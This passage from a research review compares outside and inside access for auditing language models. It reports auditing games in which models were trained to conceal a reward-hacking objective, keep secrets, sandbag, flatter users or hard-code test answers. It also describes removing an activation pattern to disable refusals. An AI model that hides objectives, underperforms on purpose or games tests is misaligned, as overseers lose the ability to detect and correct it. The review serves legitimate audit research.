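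Someone who knew which two heads to swap therefore couldn't rebuild the model's ability to recall capitals or teach it to anyone. The number of heads doesn't even carry over to the other models in the same family. Such knowledge can still be useful for controlling a model. He and colleagues also found that removing a single pattern from the activations stops models from refusing most harmful requests. Five models that had refused 65% to 91% of these requests refused at most 1.4% afterwards. The experiment shows how to switch refusal off, but not how a model recognises a harmful request.

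### From a component to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues describe what a researcher would need to add to a finding like this to explain a mechanism. They first warn that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it, and that attention heads may not be the right units for explaining the behaviour. The researcher also has to show that the model uses the information, which can be done with interchange interventions. The researcher then has to say what operation each component performs and predict which later quantities should and shouldn't change when someone alters that component.

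Even after identifying every component's role, a researcher would still have to find out how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, whose brains show preparatory activity in both halves before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Together, these results suggest that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Only recording from the neurons, or silencing only one side, would have left other explanations open.

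The last step is to check which parts of the account stay the same in other conditions and networks. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which an algorithm remained fairly stable during training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, the algorithm would be worth teaching, but not the number of heads, which would be specific to one model.

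Of the results above, the Fourier procedure gets furthest through these steps. The certified claims mostly concern whether a model uses particular components. Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence each step requires, but He and colleagues' method determines this for claims about circuits. He and colleagues say their certificates would work equally well for sparse features and for circuits that software finds. But a certificate can only test a claim that somebody has stated, and for most capabilities of large models, nobody has yet proposed a role for every component.

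## Outside and inside access compared on the same question

Most people who check an AI system for a regulator or a customer can't certify claims about its circuits, because the developer won't give them the weights. How much this limits them depends on what they want to find out. In several recent experiments, researchers hid something in a model and compared investigators who could look inside it with those who could only question it.

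### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. *White-box* access adds the weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. *Outside-the-box* access covers how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, code and internal test results.

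Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, unless the auditor assumes something about the system. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to look for harmful abilities that the developer tried to train away. A full account of the mechanism could provide evidence that a particular kind of failure won't happen, although Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to analyse large networks so thoroughly.

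One of their examples is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Comparing its replies to conservative and liberal users can reveal cases where it does. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations which kind of user it is talking to, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will treat both kinds alike. This reasoning holds if the classifier is good enough to detect the information, but a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will probably represent that fact whether or not the fact affects its answers.

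Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that auditors need at least black-box access, and that this kind of access has some advantages. Queries test the system that people will use. Training data and code are less conclusive, because the same data and training procedure can produce models that behave differently. Black-box tests also don't depend on the system's design, so auditors can reuse them when the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

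The first of these advantages applies only in comparison with access to training data and code, not white-box access, because the weights are also part of the actual system. The case against always demanding the weights depends more on cost, trade secrets and security. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing the security risk by having auditors work at the developer's offices or through an interface that runs their tests without releasing the weights. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more access. They propose treating an audit as a statistical test, so that once auditors have fixed the claim and the error rates they will tolerate, they can work out what further evidence they need.

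The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. But Cen and Alur also say that the results of black-box tests are guaranteed to match how an AI system would behave in practice, which is true only if the system doesn't respond to signs that someone is testing it.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, and investigators who haven't been told what the trait is try to find it. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. Reward hacking means seeking high scores from whatever grades the model's answers, even in ways its developers wouldn't want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

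This result shows that people can find an objective that a model has learned to hide. But we can't tell from the number of successful teams alone how much the training data contributed and how much the weights and activations did. To measure each contribution, researchers would have to give some teams the data without the weights and others the weights without the data. They would also need several teams in each group, because some teams may be better at investigating than others.

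Human teams are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced them with agents, language models that use tools and can start each investigation afresh. Most later comparisons use agents or other language models as investigators, so their results depend on both the evidence and how well the models use it.

### Models that keep a secret

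In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Some models gave hints about a secret word. Others followed an encoded instruction, or answered personal questions as though the user were a woman or, in another version, a man. A smaller language model tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without help from a tool.

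In ordinary conversations, where the replies contained clues, inside tools improved the guesses in most cases. One tool was the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into the words they would produce if that layer were the last, and another used sparse dictionaries. The same readings taken from the models before the secret training didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the improvement came mostly from what the models had learned in that training.

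Outside methods did better when the investigator asked for the secret directly. The most effective ones changed the form of the conversation so that the model no longer treated the question as one it should refuse. They succeeded more than 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, although a blind guess at the gender would be right half the time. In these two cases, inside tools also did better than using the model's reply alone, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. The secret word was much harder to find by any method.

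An earlier draft reported much better results for inside tools on the secret word. The researchers had trained those models on little besides the secret, which made their activations unusually revealing. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, most of the advantage disappeared. A model's training can therefore determine which kind of access appears to work.

### Fifty-six models and 14 behaviours

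Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to vary the training. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

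An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent did this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time overall. The three best tools raised this to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%, and all three worked from outside, using a second language model to write many varied prompts. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five inside tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points compared with chat alone. One inside tool, which changed the activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall rate to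 22.3%. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Inside tools still helped in particular cases. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight with a sparse dictionary and in 14 with a language model trained to describe activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two outside tools.

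Some of the outside tools' advantage may come from the prompts they used. Three of the five inside tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the agent could direct the best outside tools towards whatever it suspected. The agent also missed good evidence from the inside tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse dictionary picked out a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never identified the cheating.

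Improved inside methods might do better on the same models. Introspection adapters gave promising results on them, although by a more lenient measure than average success rate. *How to train your model organism* (2026), an audit of 163 models with planted clinical biases, found that the value of inside tools depended on the bias. All three inside methods tested helped the investigator find biases about race, but one of them, steering, made biases about age harder to find.

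### When a model's explanation is missing or false

An inside tool may appear useful only because the investigators didn't question the model as well as they could have. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test that controls for this. They fine-tuned 720 small language models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Each input had ten labelled fields, such as the car's colour, and the rule used one to four of them. Some models also learned to explain the true rule, others learned to give a false one, and the rest had no training in explanation.

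The investigator saw a model's answers to ten inputs, wrote down a rule, and used it to predict the model's answers to 90 others. Anyone with the weights could get those 90 answers by running the model. The researchers didn't allow this because they wanted to know whether a tool's output would help the investigator work out the rule.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

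gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

Here *Y* is the model's answer to a new input *X*, *D* is the set of answers already seen, *V* is the model's own explanation and *W* is the tool's output. *I* is the information that *W* provides about *Y* to someone who already has *X*, *D* and *V*, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If *I* is 0.02 nats, the tool can improve the best possible accuracy by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the explanation gives the whole rule correctly, *I* is zero and the tool can't improve accuracy.

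The table shows the investigator's average accuracy on new inputs. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

| Extra help | No training in explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (inside) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse dictionary (inside) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
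| Circuit tracing (inside) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked at least as well as looking inside it when the model explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, the best method was relevance patching, which traces the answer back through the network to estimate how much each field contributed. It improved accuracy by about four or five points. Sparse dictionaries and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. When the rule used four fields, no method scored above 61%, which isn't much better than guessing.

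The researchers also analysed what the inside tools were measuring. Relevance patching gave higher scores to fields that the rule used, but the sparse dictionary scores barely depended on whether a field mattered to the decision.

Knowing the form of the hidden rule helped nearly as much as the best inside tool, relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that used only the ten answers and the fact that the rule was a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the fields. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions.

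Outside methods are weakest when a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect models that deliberately score below their true ability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Some of the harmless models had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. Using questioning and probes, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly, accusing all three harmless models and missing one that was underperforming.

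Probes would have improved the investigators' predictions somewhat, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. When the researchers also allowed them to train the models, they got two out of five right, still no better than chance. Training on a single correct example did restore the full ability of both underperforming models, but it sometimes raised a harmless model's score too, so an improvement didn't prove concealment. Inside access helped in this game mainly by letting the investigators change the models and see how they responded, rather than by letting them read the models' internals.

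### Finding a flaw and explaining a capability

Queries alone can be almost enough to find a planted flaw in a smaller system. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. The researchers planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. However, its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a program written to find those kinds caught all 24 flaws. Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed their test, mostly because the effects were real but small.

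For each model, Astra also wrote a formula that closely matched the model's predictions, with an average *R*² of 0.976. On two neural networks without planted flaws, access to the weights raised the average only from 0.947 to 0.951. The formulas typically had 128 terms. Anyone can calculate with one, but a doctor would struggle to reason with it, and it needn't follow the same steps as the network.

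In most of these contests, an investigator wins by naming a tendency, which is much easier than explaining a capability. If a contest used a model secretly trained to add, the winning answer would be "It adds", and an outsider could work that out by testing the model on a few sums. But that answer wouldn't explain how the model gets from 36 and 59 to 95.

A planted tendency is also easier to find because a person chose it, so a short sentence can describe it. Nobody chose the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, and other capabilities may have no description as short. Planting a tendency usually takes a small amount of further training, and Julian Minder and colleagues found that such training can leave readable traces in the activations. Inside tools may therefore do better in these games than on behaviour that developed over the whole of training. *Would this change your answer?*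 (2026) also warns that gains measured on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

The researchers who run an auditing game also have an answer key, which doesn't exist for a capability that nobody planted. The researchers who traced the two addition paths could test their account by changing parts of the model, but they had no known correct answer to compare it with. *Pando* comes closest to having one because its researchers knew the exact rule. But they knew only which answers the rule gives, and they don't claim that the models store it as a decision tree. In Marr's terms, their answer key covers what the model computes but not the algorithm it uses.

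### What a fair test would need

Researchers could know a network's mechanism in advance by writing a program and compiling it directly into the weights, without training. For example, the look-ahead adder and the adder that passes carries along three times give the same answer to every sum, and a coin toss could decide which one to compile into each network. Investigators who saw only the outputs would identify the right procedure half the time on average. If they consistently did better, they must have had information besides the outputs. Investigators with the weights could in principle identify the procedure every time.

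A test made up only of such pairs would be unfair to outside methods, because they could never succeed. The test should also include procedures that differ in their errors, such as the adder that drops every carry after the fifth. Investigators who can look inside should still be able to ask questions, and both groups should have the same time and background information. To distinguish an explanation from a lucky guess, the researchers could ask each group to rebuild the program or to predict its answer when a particular part is disabled.

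Compiled networks have no training history, so this test couldn't measure how useful the training data is. They would probably also be tidier than trained networks, because a programmer gave each part its job. An inside method that works on them might fail on a network whose parts each do several things. Researchers could make a compiled network more realistic by training it, but the training might change the algorithm, so they could no longer be sure their answer key was correct.
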